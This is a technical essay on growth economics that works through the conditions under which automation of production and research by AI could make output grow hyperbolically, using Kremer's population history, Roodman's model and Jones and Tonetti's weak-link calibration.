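da/dt ∝ a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

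This is the power-law equation from the start, so a becomes infinite at a finite date if η is greater than one. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, or more simply

mn > 1

The product mn equals ξ/((1−α)β), which is γ. If γ = 1, then η = 1 and growth is exponential. If γ < 1, knowledge grows only as a power of time.

When all three exponents are one half, m = 1, n = 2 and η = 3/2. Then a grows as (T−t)^(−2). Knowledge is a², so it grows as (T−t)^(−4), which matches the result from exponent matching.

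### Why depreciation leaves the threshold alone

Depreciation subtracts (1−α)δk from dk/dt. Jones discusses it only briefly, saying that a drag proportional to k cannot stop feedback that is more than proportional.

When growth is fast compared with depreciation, the drag hardly matters and the exponent is η, as above. In the example with values of one half, investment grows as (T−t)^(−7) and depreciation only as (T−t)^(−6), so depreciation is a shrinking share of investment as t approaches T.

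When growth is slow compared with depreciation, capital stays close to the level that current investment can just maintain. Setting dk/dt to zero then makes k proportional to a^n, and so

da/dt ∝ k^m ∝ a^(mn)

This is more than linear if mn > 1, which is the same condition. In terms of A and K, it is also the formula that Trammell and Korinek get by setting capital proportional to output. Their shortcut therefore describes the path well while growth is slow, but once growth is fast, the path depends mainly on η.

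Depreciation cannot stop the process at the outset either, as long as α is below one. Ideas don't wear out in this model, so knowledge never falls. Capital may shrink for a while if the economy starts with too much of it, but when machines are scarce, each one adds a great deal to output, so investment exceeds depreciation again. Knowledge therefore keeps growing, and capital eventually grows too.

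### One trip round the loop

Jones calls the product γ the "loop gain". A 1% increase in knowledge, through its effects on capital and research, eventually raises knowledge by γ%.

In the first half of the loop, a 1% increase in knowledge raises capital by 1/(1−α) percent, once all rounds of reinvestment are complete. In the second half, a 1% increase in capital raises knowledge by ξ/β percent. Multiplying the two gives the effect of one full trip around the loop.

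When all three exponents are one half, a 1% increase in knowledge leads to 2% more capital, which leads to 2% more knowledge. The next round adds 4% to knowledge, and the one after that adds 8%. When α and ξ/β are both one third, a 1% increase in knowledge leads to 1.5% more capital, which leads to only 0.5% more knowledge. Later rounds add 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, so the gains shrink toward zero and total 2%, including the initial 1%.

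The sum α + ξ/β and the product γ have different values (1.5 and 2 in the first case, 0.67 and 0.5 in the second), but one is above 1 exactly when the other is. Subtracting α from both sides of α + ξ/β > 1 and dividing by 1−α, which is positive, gives γ > 1. Multiplying by β then gives Trammell and Korinek's version. The three published conditions therefore differ only in arrangement and notation.

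| | As published | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | ξ/(1−α) > β | ξ/(1−α) > β |
| Jones | (σ/(1−α)) · (β/(1−φ)) > 1 | ξ/((1−α)β) > 1 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | λ/φ + β > 1 | ξ/β + α > 1 |

Jones's version has an extra symbol, σ, because it lets output depend on A^σ. The σ reflects only how knowledge is measured. Here A is measured by how much it multiplies output, so σ is 1. If A instead counted designs, for example, σ would be needed to convert designs into output. The rate at which ideas get harder to find would then be (1−φ)/σ in terms of output, and the condition would be the same. Jones sets α, φ and the capital exponent in research all to one half and leaves σ open, which gives an explosion if σ is above one half.

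Erdil and Besiroglu also use a different model, in which the research input is a share of current output. In Jones's model and in Trammell and Korinek's, it is a stock of capital that takes time to build up. Erdil and Besiroglu's proof differs too. They split the growth of output into the growth of knowledge plus α times the growth of capital, and examine how each part depends on A at a given level of output. The first part falls as A rises, because ideas get harder to find. The second part rises, because better technology means that the same output takes less capital, so the same investment is a larger fraction of the capital stock.

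A weighted average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the corresponding weighted geometric mean, in which the weights become exponents. Erdil and Besiroglu choose the weights so that the falling and rising powers of A cancel. Only output remains:

g_Y ≥ constant × Y^p, where p = (α + ξ/β − 1)/(α + 1/β)

The denominator is positive, so p is positive exactly when the combined-returns inequality holds, and output then becomes infinite at a finite date.

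Both models have the same threshold, but they give different dates for the explosion in growth. With all three exponents at one half and research paid for directly out of output, knowledge grows as (T−t)^(−3) and capital as (T−t)^(−4). Starting from 2% knowledge growth, the explosion is then 150 years away instead of 200, because research is no longer held back while capital catches up. So even if everyone agreed on the exponents, a forecast of the date would still depend on how quickly new spending reaches research.

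### When machines make all the goods

If machines can do all the work of making goods, α is 1, and the inequality becomes 1 + ξ/β > 1. Any positive ξ satisfies it, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The reason is that capital no longer runs into diminishing returns. Output is AK, so without depreciation capital grows at the rate sA. Even if knowledge stood still, the machines would multiply exponentially, as human researchers do in the standard models. But each improvement in knowledge also makes the machines multiply faster, which makes knowledge grow faster in turn. On the path that the economy approaches,

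g_A = (ξ/(1+β)) s A

The growth rate of knowledge is proportional to knowledge itself, so ε is 1 whatever ξ and β are. These two exponents affect only the coefficient, which determines when the explosion comes. Suppose that a year's output is 30% of the capital stock and that people invest a quarter of that output. With β = 3, the explosion comes after about 53 years if ξ is 1 and after about 530 years if ξ is 0.1. An economy in which machines contribute almost nothing to research would still explode in principle, but too late to have much practical meaning.

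Depreciation matters more when α equals one. Capital then grows only if the machines build replacements faster than they wear out, so sA must exceed δ. If sA starts below δ, capital shrinks, research slows, and knowledge may level off before the machines become productive enough to replace themselves. An α below one prevents this because the remaining machines become more productive as capital shrinks.

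The argument also works when knowledge is a by-product of production rather than the result of deliberate research. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which production generates data that make machines better at their tasks. They explain how growth can become explosive using an economy in which output is AK, people save a fixed share s of it, and capital depreciates at rate δ. If A never falls, output grows at a rate of at least sA − δ, so growth becomes explosive if A rises as any positive power of output. Even steeply diminishing returns to data do not prevent this, because the data never wear out and the stock of machines keeps growing.

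Full automation is an extreme case, and scarce land would keep α slightly below one even if machines did all the work. This changes the condition very little. With α = 0.95, ξ/β has to exceed 0.05.

All these results assume that people invest a constant positive share of output. Trammell and Korinek argue that even if people saved less as they got richer, saving could not fall fast enough to undo the acceleration. In their argument, output is AK and technology improves steadily, so the return on investment keeps rising. This gives people more and more reason to postpone consumption, and they plan for consumption to grow at an increasing rate. The exception is an economy in which people's willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, households choose how much to save, and output still becomes infinite at a finite date.

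## Has extra output ever produced more researchers before?

For most of history, extra output probably did produce more researchers. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. When a better plough or a hardier strain of wheat raised the harvest, more children survived, until population growth had erased the gain in income per person. But the larger population also contained more people who might think of the next improvement. Today, extra output can raise the number of machines but not the number of researchers.

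Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes how technology improved and population grew for thousands of years while living standards hardly rose. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tests the theory by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Places with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but not noticeably higher incomes.

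### The same inequality, with people in place of machines

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this view of population with the idea that more people make more discoveries. In the notation used here, population P takes the place of capital, and land T, which is fixed, takes the place of labour:

Y = A P^α T^(1−α)

The exponent α is now the percentage by which output rises when population rises by 1%. It is below one because extra farmers have to work smaller or poorer plots. Income per person is A (T/P)^(1−α), and if it stays at subsistence, population must satisfy

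P ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

Capital obeyed the same relation when it stayed proportional to output. If everyone is a potential inventor, research input is proportional to P, and so

g_A ∝ A^(−β) P^λ ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if α + λ/β > 1, which is the combined-returns inequality again.

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's exponent, 1−α, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies produce more than crops. With α = 2/3, the returns to research, λ/β, must exceed one third.

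Population is easier to estimate for the distant past than technology, so Kremer restates the result in terms of population. The growth rate of population P is proportional to P^(λ − β(1−α)). In the simplest version, with λ = 1 and β = 0, the exponent is 1, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted this kind of hyperbola in 1960 without an economic explanation, which Kremer's model provides.

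### A million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990, most of them from a 1978 atlas by the historians McEvedy and Jones. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the intercept was close to zero, as the simple model requires. The last column of the table multiplies population by this coefficient.

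| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth in the period that followed | Growth implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
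| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The regression explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last two centuries, and an early growth rate can be five times the predicted one without worsening the fit. When Kremer let the exponent on population vary instead of fixing it at one, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the sample and the weighting. All of these are well above zero, the value that would make growth exponential.

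The growth rate could also have risen because existing technology made further advances easier, regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculates that this would require each doubling of knowledge to make knowledge grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up eightfold.

### Five regions that lost contact

The stronger evidence for an effect of population comes from the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The separated populations started with similar technology and had almost no chance to learn from each other for more than 11,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and therefore the most people, should have advanced furthest.

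By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

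| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

If size had no effect, the chance of the five regions having this order would be 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in native crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate these influences from size. The model also predicts magnitudes poorly. When Kremer chose the productivity of research to match the Old World, the model correctly predicted almost no growth in density for Australia and Tasmania, but only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

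### Fitting a hyperbola to world output

Kremer's data cover population, not output, and stop in 1990. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) modelled gross world product, the total output of all countries, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people with $400 each, in 1990 dollars) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

Roodman's model adds randomness to the power-law equation. At every instant, the growth rate of output is the sum of a term proportional to Y^ε, a constant term for depreciation, and a random shock. A shock such as a plague lowers output, and the lower output then slows growth for a long time. Roodman chose the parameters that made the observed series most likely, predicting each observation from the one before.

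The estimate of ε was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raised its growth rate by 46%. When the fitted model is run forward from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^(−69). Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, gives a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

That range doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and there are signs that it is. An economy with ε = 0.55 that will explode in 28 years should already be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, so adding nineteen years of ordinary growth pushed it back sixteen years. With an alternative series for early output and the same 2000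 cutoff, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman looked for such failures systematically by fitting the model only to data from before a given year and simulating forward. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low relative to the simulations. The model therefore captures the long acceleration but misses the suddenness of the industrial revolution and the steadiness of recent growth.

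Roodman does not expect infinite output either. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output takes off and then collapses to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Steady acceleration, or a few jumps?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the early numbers to their sources and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains the data at least as well as an acceleration that began millennia earlier.

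The evidence for the longer acceleration is fragile because it depends on the population estimate for AD 1. Kremer's figures imply that population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061% between AD 1 and 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, those rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed instead of accelerating. An error of that size is quite possible, since another estimate in Kremer's appendix is 300 million.

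Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. Random errors in the data should hide the pattern, because underestimating a population makes its later growth look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Historians could still have built their own theories into their guesses, but Kremer points out that McEvedy and Jones, if anything, thought of population growth as jumps followed by levelling off.

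The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel's post, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but did not think that this favoured jumps. Removing them also removes some of the main evidence against steady acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than a smooth hyperbola predicts. A model with three separate exponential phases fits the more reliable data since 1500 poorly, even though it has more parameters to adjust. Christiano also argued that the belief in distinct revolutions rests on much the same guesswork as the population figures. Garfinkel's case for a transition is hard to test against the data since 1500, because a transition lasting several centuries would also look like acceleration.

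Even if growth came in jumps, another jump could follow. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the last. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that on this view growth may continue at today's pace for longer than a hyperbolic trend would imply, then switch to a much faster mode. Roodman reports that in Hanson's extrapolation, output would double in a matter of days.

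For the loop from output to researchers, what caused growth to accelerate matters more than how smoothly it accelerated. Garfinkel also suggests that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before industrialisation, and that it may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data.

The second doubt is easy to reproduce. Kremer combined the historical exponent of one with post-war growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population, which gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so the returns to research are 2. This calculation treats population growth as the only source of growth in research. Economists who also count the rising share of people in research get returns of about one third. With α = 2/3, the sum α + λ/β is then about one, which puts the Malthusian loop roughly on the boundary between exponential and hyperbolic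 growth. Growth would be hyperbolic again if the exponent for land were smaller, or if ideas were easier to find in the past than they are now.

So the record fits a loop strong enough to produce hyperbolic growth, but doesn't prove it existed. Comparing the isolated regions gives the best evidence that more people led to more ideas, because the comparison doesn't depend on exact ancient growth rates.

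### How the loop broke

The simple model assumes that population keeps up with technology however fast technology improves, but real populations can grow only so fast. With α = 2/3, population must grow three times as fast as knowledge to hold income at subsistence. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and even at that rate, knowledge growth above 0.7% a year would raise income above subsistence. If knowledge grew by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 6% a year, doubling every 12 years.

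Once ideas grow faster than population, income per person rises. At first, this makes population grow faster, because fewer people die. But beyond a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that higher wages make parents' time more expensive and that better technology gives families more reason to invest in education. This change from high birth and death rates to low ones is called the demographic transition. Women worldwide had 5.0 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman, and population growth has halved since its peak.

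Kremer's fuller model, which limits how fast population can respond to income, predicts such a turning point. As growth accelerates, incomes rise until they end the acceleration. After that, extra output no longer adds people, so the exponent on A in the equation for g_A falls from λ/(1−α) − β to −β. This is the same exponent as in the standard models, where steady growth needs a rising number of researchers.

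Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this one change can explain both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the constant growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson writes that models in which ideas get harder to find can account for constant growth since 1880, and can also produce super-exponential growth when output creates people. Erdil and Besiroglu add that such models cap long-run growth at roughly the fastest rate at which the population can grow, around 3% a year, which is consistent with the historical record.

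The explanation fits the United States less well, because population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person grew at much the same pace. Other sources of growth, such as more schooling and a rising share of people in research, must have made up the difference. The end of the Malthusian loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why these other sources kept it nearly constant.

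### From people to machines

If machines could do all the work people do, extra output would again produce extra researchers, and the formula suggests that this loop would be stronger than it was in farming economies. Land's exponent in a farming economy may have been as high as one third. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income today below 5%, which would lower the threshold for the returns to research from one third to about 0.05. This conclusion comes from the model and remains untested.

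History is also a poor guide to speed. Population growth rises with income per person up to a point, then falls, whereas the growth rate of capital keeps rising with output per machine as long as people invest the same share of output. A person takes about two decades to grow up, while the computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling in less than a year. The need for factories, electricity and materials limits machines too, but the history of world population, which never grew faster than 2.1% a year, doesn't show what those limits are.

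In the demographic transition, people had fewer children as they got richer. There is less reason to expect people to invest a smaller share of output in machines as they get richer, because the owner of a machine keeps what it earns, while parents in rich countries bear most of the cost of a child and receive little of the child's later income.

In the Malthusian loop, extra output supported more children, who grew up able to do every part of an inventor's work, from noticing a problem to trying out a solution and teaching it to the neighbours. A machine that can do only some of these tasks still needs people for the rest, and extra output cannot increase the number of those people.

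## What if machines can do only part of the research?

Economists usually model partial automation by dividing work into tasks. Aghion and colleagues model AI as capital that replaces labour in a widening range of tasks. A biologist, for example, might read papers, design an experiment, run it and interpret the results. Machines might take over the reading long before they can run the experiment. How much partial automation speeds up research depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others.

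Economists usually measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between research tasks is one, no task is a bottleneck, and automating only some of them can be enough for hyperbolic growth. If it is below one, the tasks are gross complements, and those that people still do eventually limit how much the automated ones can add to research output.

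### When no task is a bottleneck

Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, and research input is the product of the amounts of work on each task, raised to the power 1/10. Doubling the work on any one task then raises research input by 7%, however little work goes into the other nine. In this case, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one.

If machines do three of the ten tasks, three tenths of the exponent move from people to capital. In general, if machines do a share f_A of the research tasks and H people do the rest, then

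R ∝ K^(f_A) H^(1−f_A)

The flow of ideas depends on R^λ, so capital's exponent in research is ξ = f_A λ.

Production works the same way. Before automation, people contribute L^(1−α) to output. If machines take over a share f_Y of the tasks that people did, capital's exponent rises from α to α + f_Y (1−α). Putting both new exponents into the combined-returns inequality gives

α + f_Y (1−α) + f_A λ/β > 1

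Subtracting α, dividing by 1−α and writing r for λ/β leaves

f_Y + f_A r/(1−α) > 1

With Erdil and Besiroglu's returns to research of 0.32 and a labour exponent, 1−α, of 0.6, automating all research and nothing else gives 0.32/0.6 = 0.53, which is too little for hyperbolic growth. Machines would also have to do more than about 47% of the work that people do in production. The table gives this threshold for other values.

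| Automated share of research | r = 0.32 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 75% | 58% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 60% | 25% | none needed |
| 100% | 47% | 0% | none needed |
| Same share as in production | 65% | 50% | 38% |

Automating research alone is enough for hyperbolic growth if r exceeds 0.6. The threshold was 1 when extra machines added nothing to production. It is lower here because capital has an exponent of 0.4 before any further automation. The calculation treats all research as one sector, although software and hardware research may behave differently from the rest.

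An elasticity of one implies that, with ten equal tasks, a laboratory that did ten billion times as much data analysis, and no more of anything else, would get ten times as much research done. This is hard to believe, because in practice the laboratory would soon run out of data to analyse.

### When the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks (not the exponent on A that had this letter in Jones's version of the condition). Let M be the amount of AI labour in research, measured so that one unit does as much as one person. If machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the others, research input is

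R = [f^(1/σ) M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With half the tasks automated and σ = 0.5, this simplifies to

R = 4/(1/M + 1/H)

and a 1% increase in AI labour raises research input by 1/(1 + M/H) percent.

| AI labour per human researcher | Research input per human researcher | Elasticity of research input to AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.01 |
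| unlimited | 4 | 0 |

Unlimited AI labour multiplies research by four for two reasons. Researchers no longer do the automated half, so they can do twice as much work on each remaining task. The automated half also takes no time, which doubles the total again, just as covering half the distance instantly doubles a traveller's average speed.

For other values, the ceiling on research input is

H/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

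With σ = 0.5, automating 90% of tasks raises the ceiling on research output to 100 times what people could do alone, and automating 99% raises it to 10,000 times. So research could grow rapidly for a long time even with bottlenecks.

But a surge under a fixed ceiling cannot become hyperbolic. Capital's exponent in research, ξ, is λ times the elasticity in the last column, so it shrinks towards zero as AI labour accumulates. The combined-returns inequality may therefore hold at first and fail later. Once research input nears its ceiling, the growth rate of knowledge falls in proportion to A^(−β), as it does with a constant number of human researchers. Knowledge then stays finite at every date. Output does too, even if machines make all the goods, because capital's growth rate cannot exceed sA.

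A human bottleneck in production hinders hyperbolic growth less than one in research. If machines do all the research but people still do some essential task in the factories, α eventually falls to zero and the condition for hyperbolic growth returns to r > 1. That is harder to meet than r > 0.6, but it can still be met.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same arithmetic to the whole economy. With σ = 0.3, if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20%. This estimate assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the gain would be nearly 50%. The calculation also leaves out the effect of faster research on later output.

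### How fast must automation advance?

The discussion so far has assumed that the set of human tasks stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, treats this speed as the difference between their model and those in which bottlenecks keep growth slow.

The formula for the ceiling shows how fast is fast enough. Suppose that whenever AI labour per researcher rises by 1%, the share of tasks that people do falls by κ%:

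1−f ∝ (M/H)^(−κ)

The ceiling on research input then rises in proportion to

H (M/H)^(κ/(1−σ))

so each 1% of extra AI labour raises it by κ/(1−σ) percent. If κ equals 1−σ, research input rises one for one with AI labour, just as if machines did all the research. A higher κ adds nothing more in the long run, because AI labour itself is then the scarce input.

Write m for κ/(1−σ), or for 1 if that is smaller. Capital's exponent in research becomes mλ, so m does the job that the automated share f_A did when the elasticity was one. If automation advances equally fast in production and research, growth is hyperbolic when

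m + m r/(1−α) > 1

With r = 0.32 and 1−α = 0.6, m must exceed 0.65. The table expresses this threshold as the share of the remaining human tasks that machines must take over each time AI labour per person doubles.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Required cut in human tasks per doubling of AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| close to 0 | 36% |

Stronger complementarity between tasks raises the required speed of automation, but only up to a point. Even if tasks could hardly substitute for each other, automating 36% of the remaining tasks per doubling would be enough. People would still be doing some essential tasks at every date before the model reaches infinity, but their share of the tasks would keep shrinking.

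For hyperbolic growth, the annual pace of automation has to keep rising, as it does when automation keeps up with a stock of machines that grows faster and faster. If machines instead take over a steady 2% of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling on research input rises by 4% a year. This has the same effect as 4% annual growth in the number of researchers, and with r = 0.32 it leads to steady knowledge growth of 1.3% a year.

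### A forecast from past automation

Jones and Tonetti ask what past automation implies about that pace. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Jones (2026) gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Research uses the economy's output, as in lab equipment models, so automating production also automates research. New ideas make machines more productive, which makes it profitable to automate more tasks. That automation raises output, which pays for more research.

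To calibrate the model, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate what fraction of them was automated in each decade. For US private business, the estimate rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Combining this with official data on output, capital and wages, they found that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs.

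Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If tasks were equally important and the elasticity between them were one, it would have risen from 33% to 81%. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now, although there is far more computing power. Both patterns fit an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, based on studies that mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour. Those values are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. But the estimates are for production, and research could be different.

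In one of the model's two main simulations, machines keep improving as they have in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
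| Capital exponent α in the long run | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Returns to research r | about 0.6 | about 1.3 |
| Loop gain | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Outcome with a constant population | growth fades | infinite income at a finite date |

These outcomes are for a baseline in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the computer-industry simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth instead eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do everything after some date, growth explodes in both simulations. With private-business rates of progress, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years, and income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend.

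The loop gain in the table is the same quantity as before, r/(1−α) when output pays for all the research. Jones and Tonetti assume that 1% more research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. In the private-business simulation, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.13% and people 0.5% more productive. Weighting these gains by 0.36 and 0.64 gives about 1.8% more output from the same inputs, so r is a third of 1.8, or about 0.6. That puts α + r just below 1, compared with about 1.7 in the computer simulation.

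Weak links matter here because they keep α at 0.36 even as nearly all tasks become automated. In the baseline, machines are worse at tasks nearer the end of the line, with no limit to how bad they get. Each 1% rise in effective machine labour per person (the number of machines times their productivity) therefore removes only about 0.25% of the remaining human tasks. With σ = 0.3, it would have to remove 0.7% to match full automation.

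The private-business case is so close to the threshold that small changes matter. With population growth of 1% a year, its long-run growth rate is 19% a year, although the economy takes centuries to approach it. One parameter determines how steeply machines' abilities fall off towards the last tasks. The paper lists it as 3.46, but the published α and loop gain match 3.93, the value listed for a neighbouring parameter, so the two values appear to have been swapped. If 3.46 were right, α would be 0.41 and the loop gain 1.14, and this simulation would also end in an explosion.

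The measurements are uncertain too. If the true pace of past automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines' and people's productivity growth in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in that version, instead of 13%. The phrase "75-year delay" in Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) also comes from a talk on those earlier results, and doesn't describe the computer-industry simulation. In March, Jones showed growth of nearly 10% by 2040 in the fast simulation. By May, the figure was 13%.

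Part of the slow simulation's acceleration comes from a fading residual, not from the loop. Jones and Tonetti include this residual, which lowers annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, to match the past. They then let it fade to zero, which eventually adds 0.6 points to annual growth.

### What sets the pace?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, order tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs for them. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of complexity. That level rises exponentially for reasons outside the model, in line with trends such as the growth of computing power.

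The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If the human brain's finite capacity limits how complex tasks can be, machines eventually reach that limit and no tasks are left for humans. If complexity has no limit and follows a power law, each doubling of machines' abilities lets them take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If that fraction is 5% and abilities double every two years, machines take over about 2.5% of the remaining tasks every year, forever. Korinek and Suh use a steady pace like this for their business-as-usual scenario, in which output grows about as fast as it has over the past century. In their scenarios where machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years, output grows roughly ten times as fast.

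In their model, the bottleneck can also disappear before automation is complete. Suppose there are nine units of machine labour for each unit of human labour, all equally productive. If machines can do 80% of tasks, people are scarce on the remaining 20%. If machines can do 95%, there are more than enough people for the last 5%, and some of them work alongside machines on automated tasks. An extra machine then adds as much as an extra person, and output is proportional to total labour, human and machine. The switch happens at 90% because machines make up 90% of all labour. As capital accumulates, this threshold rises, and the bottleneck can return unless automation advances too.

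Technology is constant in Korinek and Suh's model apart from automation, so even fully automating production gives only exponential growth. They find that growth can lead to a singularity when they add a research sector and automate enough of it.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the economy itself determines the pace, through the data that production generates. If doubling the data on a task makes machines 41% more productive at it, for example, the exponent on data, η, is 0.5.

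In this model, complementarity between tasks guarantees that human work is eventually automated, even though people do the tasks that limit output. Firms cannot abandon complementary tasks that machines do badly, so people keep doing them and generating the data that train their replacements. If automation stopped at some task, machines would still get better at it while capital became cheaper relative to labour, and at some point firms would switch to machines. More exactly, everything is automated in the long run if σ is no greater than 1/η. Above that, capital can concentrate in the tasks with the most data and leave others to people permanently, unless data from one task also help with others.

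Without investment in new machines, the human share falls slowly, as a power of time. A rough calculation with η = 0.5 makes the share proportional to 1/t, so going from 10% to 5% takes as long as the whole process up to that point. But if output also pays for more machines, growth becomes explosive even when tasks are strong complements.

The speed condition explains why. At the boundary between human and machine work, people and machines produce about the same quantity of a task. People's output per task is proportional to L/(1−f), so when machines' output per task doubles, the human share of tasks, 1−f, must roughly halve. This makes κ about 1, which is more than 1−σ for any positive σ. This holds because Farboodi and colleagues assume that, given equal data, machines are at least some fixed fraction as productive at the hardest tasks as at the easiest. Jones and Tonetti's baseline has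 no such floor, and κ is only about 0.25.

### The last tasks and the returns to research

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between slow and fast growth forecasts to economists' belief in weak links. Judging by the models, the dispute seems to be more about how hard the last tasks are for machines than about whether tasks are complements. All the models allow σ below one, and growth can still explode in each once it includes research or learning from data.

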